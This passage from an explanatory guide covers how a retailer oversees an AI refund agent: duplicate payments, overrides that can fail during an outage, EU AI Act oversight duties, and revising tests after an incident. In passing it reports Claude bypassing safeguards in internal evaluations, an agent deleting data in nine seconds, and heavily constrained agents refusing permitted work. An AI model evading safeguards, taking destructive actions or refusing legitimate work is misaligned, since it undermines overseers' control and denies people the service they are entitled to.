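4. Send a small batch of the refunds that are definitely unpaid and confirm that each arrives once.
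5. Release the rest gradually, and have a person investigate the unclear ones.

Software can make repeated requests safer. A payment request is idempotent if sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once, usually because the payment service checks the request's number and ignores repeats. But the service may store those numbers for only a limited time. If it stores them for 24 hours, an outage like Microsoft's takes up almost all of that time, and by the time staff have finished their checks, the service may treat a repeat as a new payment.

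Old messages can also cause duplicates. During the outage, Microsoft extended the time its email service spent retrying delivery from 24 to 48 hours and found no permanently lost business messages, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Suppose one of the retailer's customers emails on Thursday to ask for a refund, hears nothing, and phones on Friday, when a clerk pays her. Her email was correct when she wrote it, but it arrives on Saturday, after she has been paid, and the agent treats it as a new request.

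People must also be able to stop the agent while other systems are down. The Eurasia Review article warns that the agent, the override and the backup may all depend on the same login service. If so, the outage that makes it necessary to stop the agent could also disable the retailer's override. The retailer could arrange for two named managers to be able to phone the payment provider and have the agent's account blocked, and test this once a year.

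### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some forms of oversight for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and those used as safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts.

Article 14 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and bring the system to a safe stop.

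Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. They must report a serious incident immediately.

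Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by existing EU safety law. These dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. A system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

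An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk, because refunds are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The retailer's position would be different if it used AI to allocate tasks to its clerks or evaluate their performance. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), both uses will be covered from December 2027, and deployers will still have to ensure that the people overseeing a high-risk system are competent.

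The requirement for authority is useful even where the law does not apply, since a competent clerk who is not allowed to stop the agent can only watch. But a well-trained person with a stop button could still be far too slow to prevent a nine-second deletion. The articles do not set a general response time, so each organisation has to work out whether its people can intervene before harm occurs.

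### Revising the expected process

Once the immediate danger is over, the organisation has to change the process that allowed it. For the power banks, the retailer should give the agent all safety notices and forbid it to let customers keep a product covered by one. Then the retailer has to find the people who received the old advice. Its log contains every power bank refund, and the search should include those from before October because the cells may have been faulty from the start.

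The retailer also needs to change its tests. It checks new versions of the agent against old refunds, including some where customers kept their power banks. Unless staff correct these answers, the test will count it as an error when the agent rightly asks for a power bank back. Staff can then run the new process on October's requests to check that it would have asked for the batteries back, and on 200 ordinary refunds to check that customers with scratched lampshades can still keep them.

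A fix must handle the incident that prompted it, but passing that test is weak evidence that it will handle the next one. Anthropic's new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe actions stopped all the cases it had reported, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, but this does not show how many unreported cases they would stop. Microsoft's tests before its outage missed the fault because they used different traffic and less powerful machines than the live service. The retailer should therefore also test its new rule on products it has never had trouble with, such as heaters and toys with small magnets.

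Some changes should protect against more than the fault that prompted them. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller and to redistribute traffic differently when servers fail. If these changes work, they would also limit damage from undiscovered bugs. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour delay protects customers from careless people as well as agents.

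Adding a rule after every incident and never removing one can produce more and more false alarms. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, agents with many constraints in their instructions also refused much of the work they were allowed to do. The retailer should record which event led to each rule and what harm the rule prevents, so that somebody can later judge whether to keep it.

The review should also establish how long each step took. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine to report it, so an instant report would have removed only a ninth of the delay. Suppose a customer first mentioned a hot power bank on 6 October, a clerk wrote to the retailer's product safety mailbox on 7 October, nobody opened her message until 18 October, and the agent stopped giving the old advice on 20 October. A better detector would have saved one day at most. The retailer should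 give the mailbox an owner, and a deputy for when the owner is away.
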